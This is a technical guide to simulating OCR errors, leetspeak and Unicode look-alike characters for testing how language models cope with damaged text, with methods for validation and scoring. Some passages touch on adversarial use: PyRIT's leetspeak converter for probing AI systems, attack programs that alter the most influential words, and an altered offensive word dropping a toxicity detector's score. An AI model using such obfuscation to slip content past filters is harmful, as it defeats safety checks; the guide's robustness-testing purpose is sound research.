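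Researchers without paired texts can fall back on what Namysl and colleagues call a vanilla model. Its one setting, η, is the approximate share of characters to damage, split equally between insertions, deletions and substitutions. With η at 10%, each character has a 3.3% chance of being deleted and a 3.3% chance of being replaced by another, and each gap between characters has a 3.3% chance of gaining one. All replacements are equally likely, so an l becomes a q as often as a 1. The model can therefore match the error rate of OCR, but not the kinds of errors OCR makes. Namysl and colleagues used this model to train their programs, but took the OCR errors in their main tests from the Tesseract matrix.

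Researchers can also estimate OCR errors without transcribing anything. *Leveraging Text Repetitions and Denoising Autoencoders in OCR Post-correction* (2019) aligned similar passages in a large collection of OCR'd newspapers. If a notice appeared in several papers and one copy has "tbe" where the others have "the", then "tbe" is probably an OCR error. This works less well for errors so common that most copies share them, and two newspapers may actually have printed different words.

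### What independent sampling misses

The matrix method draws each character independently of the surrounding characters and the rest of the page. In the English test set of Namysl and colleagues, it produced a CER of 8.9% and a WER of 35.6%, close to the 37% WER that the formula for independent errors predicts for five-letter words. Results from Vesalainen and colleagues' two recognisers suggest that real errors tend to cluster, which leaves more words intact at the same CER.

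Namysl, Behnke and Köhler (2021), in *Empirical Error Modeling Improves Robustness of Noisy Neural Sequence Labeling*, looked at how errors were spread across sentences. In text generated from a confusion matrix, the share of wrong words per sentence formed a bell curve around the average, whether the matrix came from real counts or the vanilla model. In text that Tesseract read from artificially degraded images, some sentences were perfect and others were barely legible.

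For example, an archive might have 100 pages of 2,000 characters each. Independent sampling at a CER of 2% would produce an average of 40 errors per page, with nearly all pages having between 28 and 52. A real archive with the same CER might have 90 good pages with 10 errors each and 10 bad pages with 310 each. If each page holds the answer to one question, a model might easily answer the 90 questions about the good pages and be unable to answer some of the other 10. In the simulated archive, all 100 questions would be of medium difficulty.

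The researcher can fix this by measuring the CER of each page in a real sample, drawing one of these values at random for each simulated page, and scaling the matrix to match. *Scrambled text* (2024) similarly varied how errors were spread across the words in a document. For each CER, it drew a WER from real newspaper and archive texts with about the same CER. When the WER is low, the same number of character errors falls in fewer words.

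The scrambledtext library lets users set both the word error rate (WER) and the character error rate (CER). *Overcoming Copyright Barriers in Corpus Distribution Through Non-Reversible Hashing* (2026) used it to add simulated OCR errors to novels, and describes anything beyond a WER of 20% and a CER of 5% as heavy damage.

Errors that involve several characters are harder to simulate with a confusion matrix of single characters. Suppose that a text has 100,000 gaps between characters and 1,000 m's, and that the recogniser reads 10 of the m's as rn. The alignment records each of these as an m that became an r, followed by an inserted n. The matrix therefore gives each m a 1% chance of becoming r and each gap a 0.01% chance of gaining an n. The simulator produces rn only if it draws both errors at the same place, which happens to one m in a million instead of one in a hundred. Instead, it produces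 errors such as "rodern" for "modern" and inserts a few stray n's elsewhere in the text.

The solution is to count neighbouring edits as one unit, so that the table has entries for m → rn and cl → d. The simulator then has to look for pairs such as cl before it treats the letters separately. This is not difficult, but it requires more data, because each pair is rarer than either of its letters.

Some confusions depend on how the recogniser reads the whole word. *A Comparative Evaluation of Digitization Pipelines for Historiographical Sources* (Gómez Rey, Callejo and colleagues, 2026) describes a question-answering system that named the Visigothic king Liuva II as "Liuva 11" because the OCR software had misread the Roman numeral as an Arabic one. A matrix that independently turns each I into 1 in 2% of cases will change both I's only 0.04% of the time. In 3.9% of cases it will produce "I1"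 or "1I", which is less likely to mislead anyone because it looks wrong.

Namysl and colleagues also damaged each word separately, so spaces never changed. To produce errors like "undvon", a simulator has to treat the space as a character and run on whole lines.

Layout errors need a separate step. In *REVISE*, Shim, Hong and Lim (2026) created training data that imitates OCR software reading straight across columns. They cut the text into lines of fixed length, set some sections in several columns, and then read each row from left to right. For example, if the left column says "The mayor opened / the new bridge" and the right column says "Wheat prices fell / sharply in May", the result is "The mayor opened Wheat prices fell the new bridge sharply in May".

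After this step, Shim and colleagues randomly insert, delete, substitute and swap characters, and add or remove spaces, with an adjustable rate for each kind of error. The rate for swaps, such as "Guage" for "Gauge", should probably be low in an OCR test. Shim and colleagues attribute these errors to miscalculated character positions, but swaps are much more typical of typing.

### Rendering text and reading it back

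Instead of describing what OCR does, a researcher can run it. The steps are:

1. Draw the clean text as an image, in a font that suits the documents of interest.
2. Degrade the image, for example with blur, stains, faded ink or print that shows through from the other side.
3. Run an OCR engine on the image.
4. Align the output with the original text, to measure the damage and to find out what happened to the words that matter.

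Namysl and colleagues (2021) generated OCR errors by rendering 10 million English sentences in 90 fonts, distorting the images at random and reading them with Tesseract. In the paper's example of the alignment step, "Google is a nice search engine." becomes ".Googie 1s a mice search engine". The output has an inserted full stop at the start, three substituted characters and a deleted full stop at the end. The change from "nice" to "mice" is also a real-word error.

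Because this method runs a real OCR engine on images of text, it reproduces many errors that a matrix misses. The engine splits and merges letters, joins words, and can misread the Roman numeral II as 11. A badly degraded image produces a cluster of errors. The correct text is already known, so nobody has to transcribe anything, and the method works with any existing set of test questions.

This method has no direct control for the error rate, however, so the researcher has to try several strengths of degradation and measure the CER of each. The images are also easier for OCR than real pages, in ways that are hard to notice. If each one contains a single sentence, there are no columns to confuse, no page edge and no facing page. Digital fonts also lack the variation of worn metal type, which prints the same letter a little differently each time.

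The effect of simulated damage depends heavily on how it is applied. *Evaluating In-Context Learning and Retrieval Strategies for Devanagari Post-OCR Correction* (2026) rendered 20,000 Hindi and Marathi sentences in one font, at 32 points, on a white background. It then applied one random effect from Augraphy, a library that imitates the wear of paper and printing, such as dirty rollers or bleeding ink. Before running Tesseract, it drew the clean text again on top of the degraded image to keep the letters clear. This leaves the damage mostly in the background and hides much of the effect of bleeding ink, which can make two letters touch.

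Running OCR on millions of images takes a lot of computing time, and the same image always gives the same errors. Namysl and colleagues therefore used their 10 million sentence pairs to train a neural network that turns clean text into damaged text, as a translation program turns English into French. The network writes the damaged text one character at a time, based on the clean text and what it has already written. It can therefore learn that an r written in place of an m is often followed by an n. Because it picks each character at random, using the probabilities it has learned, it can damage the same sentence in many ways.

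### Using real OCR output

The most realistic test uses OCR text from real scanned pages, along with a manually checked transcription. Testers then don't have to guess which errors occur, how they cluster or how column layouts affect the text. The historical passages in MultiOCR-QA come from such material.

The work is mostly manual. To compare thirteen ways to extract text from PDF files, Gómez Rey and colleagues transcribed about 225 pages by hand, about 15 from each of 15 Spanish documents. They chose three documents from each of five groups: poor scans with handwritten notes in the margins, pages with several columns, clean scans, files created digitally, and scans with no text layer.

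A PDF's text layer is the text that people can search and copy. Anyone who collects real OCR output should find out where this layer came from. It is the original text if the file was exported from a word processor, but in a scan it may be the output of an unknown OCR engine from many years ago. A script that copies the text from a folder of PDFs can therefore collect a mixture of perfect text and output from several generations of OCR.

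Real pages rarely come with questions and answers, so Xu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Learning for Text Classification with Multi-source Noise Simulation*, made images from test sentences they already had. They hired more than 20 people to copy by hand and photograph about 2,000 Chinese sentences for each of three tasks, such as spotting metaphors. They then ran two commercial handwriting recognisers on the photographs, which gave error rates of 3.42% and 6.11%. A team testing printed material could do the same with a printer and a scanner, at a much lower cost.

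The gap between the two engines also matters for real data, because a model's score on one engine's errors may not predict its score on another's. Researchers also cannot use a fixed set of pages to measure what happens as the damage increases, because the errors on each page do not change. They therefore often use real pages to see how a model does in practice and simulated ones to vary the error rate.

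A program can also learn to generate OCR errors from a modest amount of real OCR output. Xu and colleagues trained a generator like that of Namysl and colleagues on about 40,000 pairs of human and OCR transcriptions, because some errors span several characters. In one of their examples, an OCR engine turned a sentence meaning "The tortoise meditated" into one meaning "Jet black box". They suspect that the engine misread the character for "tortoise" and then favored a character meaning "black" that forms a common word with the character before it. A table that changes each character separately would almost never produce this sentence.

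### How vision-language recognisers err

The tortoise sentence resembles the errors of vision-language recognisers. These models predict each token partly from the text they have already produced, so when the image is unclear, that text can determine the prediction.

*When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella, Mariño and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 OCR systems on documents from the Uruguayan military dictatorship of 1973 to 1985. The documents come from the Berrutti Archive, a microfilm collection of over 3 million pages, mostly typewritten reports by government agencies. The Uruguayan human rights institution authorised the release of 175 page images. These are hard to read because the scanner stored each pixel as black or white, and because they have a lot of noise and other defects. Since the archive is sensitive, the researchers used only systems they could run on their own computers.

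Four of the systems were traditional, ten were vision-language models made for OCR, and three were general vision-language models. One of the general models, Qwen 3.6, was tested once with its reasoning mode and once without. The table gives the median and mean error rates, in per cent.

| System | Kind | Median CER | Mean CER | Median WER | Mean WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6, reasoning | General | 1.72 | 11.17 | 5.01 | 15.12 |
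| Qwen 3.6 | General | 2.01 | 9.19 | 5.54 | 18.58 |
| Gemma 4 | General | 3.27 | 10.06 | 9.40 | 24.29 |
| Surya-OCR | Made for OCR | 4.00 | 8.87 | 11.38 | 19.13 |
| Hunyuan-OCR | Made for OCR | 4.07 | 12.46 | 13.80 | 27.57 |
| MinerU2.5-Pro | Made for OCR | 4.19 | 9.38 | 11.82 | 18.78 |
| Chandra-OCR 2 | Made for OCR | 4.38 | 13.19 | 10.45 | 22.86 |
| GLM-OCR | Made for OCR | 4.43 | 10.68 | 12.43 | 21.60 |
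| Qianfan-OCR | Made for OCR | 4.45 | 23.75 | 12.77 | 37.69 |
| Dots-MOCR | Made for OCR | 4.50 | 10.36 | 12.50 | 22.33 |
| MiniCPM-V 4.5 | General | 5.24 | 9.26 | 14.43 | 17.79 |
| Dots-OCR | Made for OCR | 5.54 | 19.82 | 14.21 | 27.87 |
| DocTR | Traditional | 5.74 | 10.23 | 25.15 | 31.43 |
| PaddleOCR-VL 1.5 | Made for OCR | 5.97 | 12.06 | 14.80 | 21.17 |
| DeepSeek-OCR2 | Made for OCR | 6.20 | 22.45 | 16.14 | 43.65 |
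| PP-OCRv5 | Traditional | 8.18 | 10.87 | 22.42 | 27.33 |
| Tesseract | Traditional | 11.86 | 20.92 | 29.63 | 41.21 |
| EasyOCR | Traditional | 20.70 | 25.41 | 62.28 | 59.47 |

The worst vision-language model beats the best traditional OCR system on median WER. But DocTR, a traditional system, has a mean CER of 10.23%, which is lower than that of nine of the 14 vision-language entries, including Qwen 3.6 in reasoning mode. Gardella and colleagues' conclusion that vision-language models consistently beat traditional OCR on these measures therefore does not hold for mean CER.

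The means are so high because the models occasionally fail completely. If 165 of the 175 pages had an average CER of 2%, ten pages with a CER of about 160% would raise the mean to 11%. A CER can get that high when a model repeats the same words over and over. In the study, this often happened on pages with long rows of dots. In other cases, a model left out a large part of the page.

The remaining errors that Gardella and colleagues describe are less obvious:

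- Some models corrected the original spelling. Qwen 3.6 in reasoning mode corrected "avejas", a misspelling of the Spanish word for bees, but left "permamentes" as it was.
- Some invented text. Where the image was unreadable, most of the models that the study compared wrote plausible words, and different models wrote different ones. In lists of names, some models added people who were not on the page.
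- Some replaced a word with another of the same type, such as one person's name with another's or one country with another. In most of the examples, the original was perfectly legible.

The models had instructions not to correct or invent anything, and to write "[ilegible]" wherever they couldn't read the text. Surya-OCR corrected less than the others, but when it was uncertain about a word, it often output an English one, although the documents were in Spanish. The study gives examples of these errors but not their frequencies.

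*Reading or Guessing?* (Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly how much such models rely on the language. It compared five vision-language models with two traditional recognisers, Tesseract and Kraken, on Ancient Greek and Arabic books. In one experiment, the researchers scrambled the characters of a text, rendered the result as an image and asked for an exact transcription. The letters were as clear as before, so a system that relied only on their shapes should have done about as well as on normal text.

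All the systems did worse, but the vision-language models declined much more. With the heaviest scrambling, their median CER rose by 13 to 42 percentage points in Greek and by 11 to 26 in Arabic, compared with 3 to 6 points in both languages for the traditional recognisers. Changing the order of whole words had little effect on any system. The vision-language models may have been correcting the scrambled text, though Karamolegkou and colleagues note that they may instead be worse at reading unfamiliar sequences.

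A model that writes a fluent but wrong word may still have used the page image. For three models, the researchers compared the probability of each Greek output token with and without the image. When olmOCR-2-7B wrote a fluent but wrong word, the image had contributed less than it did to ordinary misreadings, whereas for Qwen3-VL-8B it had contributed more.

On real scans, only the vision-language models got stuck in repetition, added formatting code or switched to another alphabet. Repetition was rare, affecting 1.1% of olmOCR-2-7B's Greek pages and between 0.1% and 1.5% of the Arabic outputs for the five models. When these models got a word wrong, the result was more often a real word.

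### Imitating errors that depend on the sentence

A character table will almost never reproduce an error that turns one name into another, because the chance of each substitution depends only on the letter being replaced. For example, a recogniser might turn "Pedro" into "Pablo". A table would have to change e to a, d to b and r to l in the same word. If each change had a 1% probability, which is generous, this would happen about once in a million times. Nearly all the other errors would give strings such as "Padro" and "Pebro", which a reader recognises as mistakes.

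A simulator is even less likely to add a name, since it would have to insert a dozen characters in a row that happened to spell one. It also can't reproduce a recogniser's corrections, such as changing "avejas" to "abejas", because a table only adds errors. Raising the error rate doesn't make the simulation more realistic in these respects.

The most faithful way to simulate a vision-language model's errors is to draw and degrade the text as before, then have such a model read the image. The degradation must be heavy enough to cause errors, which may take some experimenting, because these models read clean print well. Famous passages are a poor choice because the model may fill in the illegible parts correctly from memory. With enough pairs of clean and recognised text, researchers should also be able to train an error generator, as Xu and colleagues did for handwriting.

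Another way is to ask a language model to write the errors. Each prompt in *DOCR-Inspector* (2025) tells the model that it is an expert in simulating OCR errors, describes one type of error, and gives rules, an output format and examples. One prompt asks the model to rewrite ordinary text as a table, as if OCR software had mistaken it for one. The model may split sentences between cells or put words in the wrong row or column. Similar prompts could ask for a modernised spelling, an extra name in a list or a plausible word in place of an illegible one.

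Prompting a language model to add OCR errors produces some that no substitution table can, but the model is only imitating OCR errors, and nothing ensures that they occur at a realistic rate. The model may also change text it was supposed to leave alone. Comparing its output with the original will reveal every change. A short script may be enough for a few specific errors. For example, it can replace a name with another from a list and record which questions the change affects.

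### Checking a simulator against real output

A small sample of real OCR text is enough to check most of the assumptions behind these simulators. The sample needs a correct transcription and should exclude any pages used to build the simulator. The researcher runs the simulator on the transcription and compares the output with the real OCR text. Both versions come from the same passage, so any difference between them comes from the errors.

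Almost any simulator can match the overall CER of real OCR output, even one that turns l into q. Comparing CER page by page is more informative because it shows whether the simulator produces both good and terrible pages. It also helps to compare WER, since its relation to CER varies considerably. On the Uruguayan documents, DocTR and the vision-language model PaddleOCR-VL 1.5 had similar median CERs, at 5.74% and 5.97%, but their median WERs were 25.15% and 14.80%. On the Greek pages of Karamolegkou and colleagues, the vision-language model had the higher WER. Kraken and LightOnOCR-1B both had a CER of 4.1%, but their WERs were 11.7% and 17.8%. A researcher therefore has to measure the WER rather than infer it from the type of recogniser.

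The researcher next compares the most frequent confusions in the real and simulated OCR text. This means aligning each version with the transcription, counting the errors, including those involving spaces, and listing the top twenty or so. Neighbouring edits should count as one error, or m → rn will be missing from the list, just as it is from the matrix. If l → 1 accounts for 10% of the real errors and 9% of the simulated ones, the simulator reproduces that confusion well. If m → rn is near the top of the real list but missing from the simulated one, the simulator needs an entry for it.

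The share of wrong words that appear in a dictionary, known as real-word errors, indicates how hard the errors are to notice. If the share is 25% in the real text but 8% in the simulated text, the simulated errors are too easy to notice, and a model that looks for misspellings will do better on the test than it would in practice. The dictionary should suit the period and subject of the text, and it has to be the same for both versions. The sample also has to be large enough. With 200 wrong words, a share of 25% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points.

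These counts give little information about invented or missing passages. Anyone testing a vision-language recogniser should also look for long stretches of output that match nothing on the page, and long stretches of the page that are missing from the output. They should check names, dates and amounts separately, since a changed name barely affects the CER.

Finally, the researcher can test the language model on the same questions with the real OCR text and with the simulated text. If it gets 80% right with one and 60% with the other, the simulator differs from real OCR in some way that affects the model's accuracy, even if all the counts agree. Similar scores are some evidence that the errors are alike, but not proof, because the model may fail different questions in each version.

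## How to generate leetspeak and look-alike substitutions

Generating leetspeak takes less preparation than simulating OCR errors. People choose these substitutions, so the researcher doesn't have to match a machine's error rates and can use a short program with a substitution table. The program's settings determine how hard the text is to read and whether anyone could still answer the question from it.

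### Choosing the settings

The table below covers the nine letters that Zychlinski and Kainan replaced in their prompts.

| Letter | a | b | e | g | i | l | o | s | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 4 | 8 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 7 |

These letters make up about 58% of the letters in ordinary English, so a program that replaces all of them still leaves about two letters in five unchanged. Other tables add symbols. *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (Eger, Şahin and colleagues, 2019) gives the example "w!k!p3d!4", which has an exclamation mark for each i.

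If the table lists several replacements for a letter, the program can use the same one every time or pick one at random. The leetspeak converter in PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source toolkit for probing AI systems, uses the first replacement unless the user switches to random choice. Fixed substitution is closer to how people write leetspeak. Random choice produces a different text on every run, so the researcher should save the altered text and give each model the same copy.

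PyRIT converts every word by default, but it accepts a rule for selecting words. The selection can matter more than the number of characters changed. Eger and colleagues scored insulting comments with a toxicity detector. When they altered an offensive word in one comment, the score fell from 3.29 to 0.11. When they put an accent on the h of "he" in another comment, the score barely changed, from 3.26 to 3.39.

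According to Roth and colleagues, many attack programs rank words by their influence on the model's output and alter the most influential ones first. Altering influential words shows how badly a model can fail, while altering random words shows how it does on average. But the ranking depends on the model, so a text altered to mislead one model isn't a fair basis for comparing it with others.

The substitution rate is the share of eligible characters or words that the program changes, but the same rate can change different amounts of text. With the table above, replacing 30% of the eligible letters changes only about 17% of all letters. VIPER, Eger and colleagues' program, decides separately for each character whether to replace it, so at a rate of 30%, a five-letter word has a 17% chance of staying intact. In *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations*, Seth, Stureborg and colleagues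 (2023) instead multiply the word's length by the rate and round down. At 30%, their program changes exactly one letter in every five-letter word, or 20% of the letters. Researchers can make results comparable by reporting the CER of the finished text along with the rate setting.

The generator also needs a rule for digits already in the text. The table above changes only letters, so "150" stays "150", but this is not enough to protect the number.

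### What the substitutions lose

With every eligible letter replaced, "The total is 150 litres" becomes

7h3 70741 15 150 117r35

Only two of the 16 letters, h and r, are unchanged, and the CER is 61%. Of the five words, only "150" stays the same, but nothing marks it as the original number, since "15" and "70741" also look like numbers. Someone who knows the code can probably work out the sentence, because "The total is" is a common opening. Shorter sentences provide less context. For example, "It is 15" becomes "17 15 15".

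Running the table in reverse does not restore the text. A program that turned every digit back into a letter would turn "150" into "iso" or "lso", because it can't distinguish digits that replaced letters from digits in the original text. The string "70741" has 48 possible readings, because the 1 could stand for i, l or 1, and each of the other four digits could stand for a letter or itself.

Because "i" and "l" both become 1, some text is ambiguous even if the original contains no numbers. "117r35" could stand for "iitres", "iltres", "litres" or "lltres", but only "litres" is a word. However, "The bridge may fall" and "The bridge may fail" both become "7h3 8r1d63 m4y f411", so a reader can't tell which was meant. The table also discards capitals, so "IT" and "it" both become "17".

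A researcher can avoid most of these problems by changing the generator. It can use ! for i, so that 1 replaces only l. It can also skip any word that would become all digits, which would leave "total" and "is" unchanged in the example. This may also make the text easier for people to read, because Perea and colleagues suspected that words made entirely of digits are harder to recognise. The result is a little milder than some real leetspeak, but a wrong answer is more likely to mean that the model could not read the text. For questions about amounts, dates or codes, it is safest to check each altered passage by hand.

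### Where look-alike characters come from

Leetspeak digits are a small part of the available look-alikes. Researchers find others in hand-made lists or Unicode's data on confusable characters, or by having a program compare images of characters.

Eger and colleagues' hand-made list gives one replacement for each of the 52 capital and small letters, always the same letter with a mark above or below it, such as ĉ for c. Because a person chose every entry, the text stays readable even if the program replaces nearly every letter. However, some models remove such marks before processing the text. Seth and colleagues found that the tokeniser of BERT, an older language model, turns "Ťĥâňk ýôŭ" back into "Thank you". Such a model might get a perfect score on accented text only because the accents were removed. Running a few altered sentences through the tokeniser before testing would reveal this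 problem.

Eger and colleagues also built a longer list automatically by matching Unicode's descriptions of characters, which contain little information about shape. The list's entries for i include the Cyrillic small letter i (и), which looks more like a backwards N.

Unicode's own list of look-alikes is a file called confusables.txt. It accompanies Unicode Technical Standard 39, the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2025), which helps software detect deceptive names, such as "paypal" with a Cyrillic а. The file assigns each character a prototype, which is the character or sequence that represents all its look-alikes. For example, the prototype of the Cyrillic с is the Latin c, and the prototype of œ is o followed by e. To compare two strings, a program converts each one to a "skeleton":

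1. Separate accented letters into a base letter and an accent.
2. Remove invisible characters.
3. Replace each remaining character with its prototype.
4. Separate any accented letters again.

The strings are confusable if their skeletons are the same. (Text that runs from right to left needs an extra step, which puts the characters in the order in which they appear on the screen.)

A generator uses the file in reverse. To replace a c, it looks up all the characters whose prototype is c and picks one. Deng, Linsky and Wright (2020), in *Weaponizing Unicodes with Deep Learning*, counted about 5,000 single characters in the data. The 4,666 that their computers could display formed 1,313 groups. Most groups had ten members or fewer, and the largest had 71.

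Many of these replacements are nearly impossible to see, but some are less convincing. Under the standard, if one character looks like a second and the second looks like a third, the first counts as looking like the third. According to the standard, the test may therefore be "overly inclusive". For instance, the Coptic letter ⲥ is in the same group as c because both resemble a Greek letter. Such entries are marked with an extra comment in the file, so a generator can leave them out.

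Skeletons also can't be used to restore the original text. The prototype of the digit 1 is a lowercase l, so the skeleton of "150" begins with an l. Developer paultendo's blog post *Unicode ships one confusable map. You need two* gives another example. The prototype of the old long s (ſ) is f, which it looks like. But NFKC, a Unicode conversion that replaces variant characters with plain ones, turns it into s, the letter it stands for.

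The list also changes over time. The Unicode Consortium published version 18.0 of *The Unicode® Standard* (2026) on 16 September. According to the notes for reviewers, *BETA Unicode® 18.0.0*, the new version removes many unused lines from the confusables file and adds or corrects others that the public had reported. Researchers who use "Unicode's confusables" a year apart may therefore produce different texts from the same settings unless they record the version.

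Comparing images of characters can find look-alikes that nobody has listed. Eger and colleagues drew each of the first 30,000 Unicode characters as a 24 by 24 pixel image and recorded the brightness of its 576 pixels. VIPER replaces a letter with one of the 20 characters whose pixel values are closest to its own. This method finds 1 for i and the Greek Λ for A.

This source is the most likely of the three to produce unreadable text. The program compares only shapes, so it may replace an h with a b and turn "hat" into "bat". In Eger and colleagues' study, it also altered digits and punctuation, which the other lists left alone. *Visual Attack and Defense on Text* (2020) found that many of the supposed neighbours of Q look nothing like a Q. The paper also points out that comparing pixels can miss look-alikes that differ in size or position.

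Comparing the images with a neural network does not necessarily solve this. Seth and colleagues generated 400 pairs of altered words with different methods and judged which word in each pair was easier to read. They preferred the plain pixel method's version in 73% of its comparisons, compared with 66% for CLIP, 41% for BEIT and 23% for DETR, which are neural networks built for general image tasks. Deng and colleagues trained a network specifically to recognise the same character in different fonts and positions. It proposed 8,452 look-alikes that were not in Unicode's list, but after inspecting a random sample, the researchers claimed only that some were likely to be correct.

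Some letters have many more look-alikes than others. In another post, *793 Unicode characters look like Latin letters but aren't (yet) in confusables.txt*, paultendo reports an automated search across 230 fonts. Nearly half of the characters it found are vertical strokes from little-used scripts, which are presumably useful mainly as replacements for l and I. Some characters also don't display on an ordinary computer, so a reader would see an empty box or something similar instead. Deng and colleagues used Google's Noto fonts together with the standard Windows and Mac fonts, and these covered only 116,294 of the 143,859 characters then in Unicode.

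### Checking that people can read the result

If nobody can read the altered text, a model's failure to read it is not very informative. The most direct way to check readability is to show people the altered text and ask them to type the original.

Eger and colleagues did this with six university employees and students who spoke English at a native or near-native level. The participants restored between 60 and 120 sentences for each kind and amount of alteration. Even when VIPER replaced 80% of the characters, the participants got at least 93% of the characters right on average. They made more mistakes with neighbours chosen by image than with those chosen by Unicode description, and had particular trouble with numbers. This matters for a test because the characters people misread may include the one number that the question asks about.

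Participants copied only 72.5% of the unaltered sentences perfectly, because they made spelling mistakes or typed the wrong kind of quotation mark. They copied 75% of the sentences with accented letters perfectly. Without the unaltered sentences for comparison, the researchers might have blamed the accents for the errors in the other 25%.

Typing out sentences takes time, so Seth and colleagues collected quick judgements instead. They used image similarity to make 21,660 pairs of altered versions from 7,600 common English words of four to 14 letters. Workers on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, saw each pair without the original word. They chose the more legible version, or said that both were equally legible or that they could read neither. A batch of 20 pairs usually took 30 to 45 seconds. The researchers kept the work of 150 people and excluded 686 who failed the first quality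 check.

The task got harder over three rounds, as the two versions in each pair became more alike. Three people judged each pair in the test set. All three agreed on 49.1% of the pairs, and two of the three agreed on another 43.6%.

However, a click does not prove that the person read the right word. Somebody who sees "ban" will find it legible even if the original was "man". Seth and colleagues left out three-letter words for this reason, but longer words can have the same problem, such as "hatch" and "batch".

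They then trained several models to predict the judgements. The best, based on TrOCR, takes an image of the altered word beside the original and scores the altered word's legibility. On words that were not in the training data, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.91. About 91% of the words it classified as legible were legible according to the annotators, and it found about 90% of all the legible words. When people had preferred one version of a word to another, the model picked the same one 86% of the time.

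A simpler model used only the share of letters changed and each replacement's rank in the list of neighbours. Its F1 score was 0.67, slightly worse than the 0.68 that comes from calling every word legible. A rule such as "change at most 30% of the letters" therefore doesn't reliably keep text readable, because legibility also depends on which letters change and what replaces them.

The TrOCR model is also less reliable for heavily altered words, where a researcher would need it most. Its F1 score fell to 0.73 when the program's target was to replace more than 40% of a word's letters. The model also did worse on words that people disagreed about, scoring 0.96 where all three annotators agreed and 0.85 where only two did.

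Seth and colleagues note that the annotators saw each word alone, so people could probably read some of the "illegible" words in a sentence. The data also covers only replacements of one character by another, not forms such as `/\/\` for M. Because the annotators were told that every string was an altered word, the data can't show whether a reader would mistake "70741" for a number.

A sensible procedure is to use a model of this kind to discard the worst candidates, then give a sample of complete test passages to people who have not seen the originals. These readers should type out the text and answer the test questions. If they can't find the answer in a passage, the researcher should remove that passage or report it separately.

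### Why heavy confusable substitution does not imitate OCR

Some benchmarks describe text full of Unicode confusables as OCR noise. Such text has little in common with actual OCR output, although OCR software also mixes up characters that look alike.

The most obvious difference is the error rate. In Hou and colleagues' SubTokenTest, each letter has a 90% chance of replacement, so only one five-letter word in 100,000 would stay intact. Counting spaces and punctuation, the character error rate (CER) is roughly 70%. EasyOCR, the least accurate system on the badly degraded Uruguayan documents, had a median CER of 20.7%.

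Lowering the rate does not solve the problem, because the characters are different too. Deng and colleagues point out that OCR software usually recognises only a small part of Unicode. An engine set up for English may read an l as a 1, but it cannot output a Cyrillic а. If you printed and scanned a text full of Cyrillic look-alikes, the engine would probably return ordinary Latin letters. Seth and colleagues mention an earlier proposal to clean text this way. It does not work for leetspeak, whose characters differ in shape from the letters they replace. When Seth and colleagues gave TrOCR an image of "Mex!(0", it returned "Mex!(0", not "Mexico". Vision-language recognisers are a partial exception to the limit on characters, since Karamolegkou and colleagues saw them switch to another alphabet on real scans.

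A person still sees the right word when a good confusable replaces a letter, but an OCR error such as "dear" for "clear" changes the word for both people and models. A model could learn to map every Cyrillic а back to a Latin one and still fail to detect that "dear" was a mistake.

OCR errors also occur in different places from generated substitutions. A confusable generator usually gives every eligible letter the same chance of replacement and leaves spaces alone, while OCR errors cluster on poor-quality pages and also affect spaces and column order. A list of Unicode confusables cannot reproduce this pattern at any substitution rate.

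## How to run the test and read the scores

### Restoring the text and using it

A test with damaged text can measure whether a model can write out the original, or whether it can still do its usual task, such as answering a question. These need separate scores because a model can succeed at one and fail at the other.

*Unnatural Error Correction* (Cao, Kojima and colleagues, 2023) tested models on both restoring text with shuffled letters and answering questions about it. The paper used multiple-choice questions about recent news, each with a sentence or two of evidence, and shuffled the letters in the evidence. When the letters in every word were shuffled, GPT-4 removed more than 95% of the character errors but kept only 87.8% of its question-answering performance.

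One reason for such a gap is that a few remaining errors can do a lot of harm. If a model restores everything in a sentence except one surname, its restoration score will be high, but it will fail a question about that person. A model may also interpret the corrupted text less accurately when the prompt doesn't ask it to restore the text.

A model can also answer correctly without being able to read most of the scrambled text. In one of Cao and colleagues' examples, the question is which golfer won the 2023 Masters, and the evidence begins "oJn amRh wno". The choices are Phil Mickelson, Jon Rahm, Tiger Woods and Scottie Scheffler, so a model can pick Jon Rahm just by matching the letters of the first two words. Restoration is an unusual task, so a low restoration score may only mean that the model misunderstood the instruction.

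Salaun, Ayon and colleagues (2026), in *AIRRI*, found a similar mismatch with OCR. They turned nine university assignments into images meant to confuse OCR software, ran three recognisers on them and asked ChatGPT to complete the assignments from the output. EasyOCR's text had a CER of 56%, and ChatGPT lost 22% of the marks. GOT-OCR2's text had a lower CER, 48%, but ChatGPT lost 44%. Each assignment was worth two marks and ChatGPT had one attempt, so the difference is four marks out of 18 and could be chance. Still, ChatGPT earned most of the marks from EasyOCR's text, which had more than one edit for every two characters.

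### Setting up the comparison

The basic test compares a model's answers to clean and altered versions of the same items:

1. Choose items with known answers, and check that the clean text contains enough information to answer them.
2. Decide which part of the input to damage.
3. Make altered versions at several substitution rates.
4. Make control versions with equally many random edits.
5. Set aside the items that no reader could answer from the altered text.
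6. Run the model on every version with the same instructions and settings, and score all the answers by the same rule.

A single substitution rate can give a misleading comparison, since two models may do equally well with light damage and very differently with heavy damage. Cao and colleagues shuffled 20%, 50% and 100% of the words. It helps to keep the changes from the lower rate and add new ones for the higher rate, so that a passage doesn't lose a crucial name at 20% and get it back at 50% by chance. Running the clean version twice also helps, because it shows how many answers change even when the text stays the same.

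The control shows whether the kind of error matters or only the number. For leetspeak, it replaces the same letters with digits that don't resemble them, like "M6T2R76L" in Perea and colleagues' experiment. If a model loses 5 points with leetspeak and 20 with the unrelated digits, it is making some use of the correspondence between leetspeak digits and letters. If it loses 20 with both, that correspondence isn't helping. A control for OCR errors needs the same number of insertions, deletions and substitutions in the same places as the simulated text. For example, where the simulator turns m into rn, the control would replace m with two random letters.

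As a harsher control, Cao and colleagues replaced all the letters in the evidence with random ones, except in a few words that the shuffling also left alone. This made the evidence useless, so any correct answers had to come from the question, the choices, the model's memory or luck. Because the news was from March to August 2023, the models were unlikely to know the answers already, but this safeguard no longer works for models trained on later data.

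How to interpret a wrong answer depends on where the text is damaged. The examples below are for the question "When did the mayor open the bridge?", whose answer is 1897.

| Damaged part | Example | Possible reason for a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "Rep1y w1th the y3ar 0nly" | The model did not understand the task |
| Passage, except the answer | "The rnayor opcned the hridge in 1897" | The model could not tell which fact the question was about |
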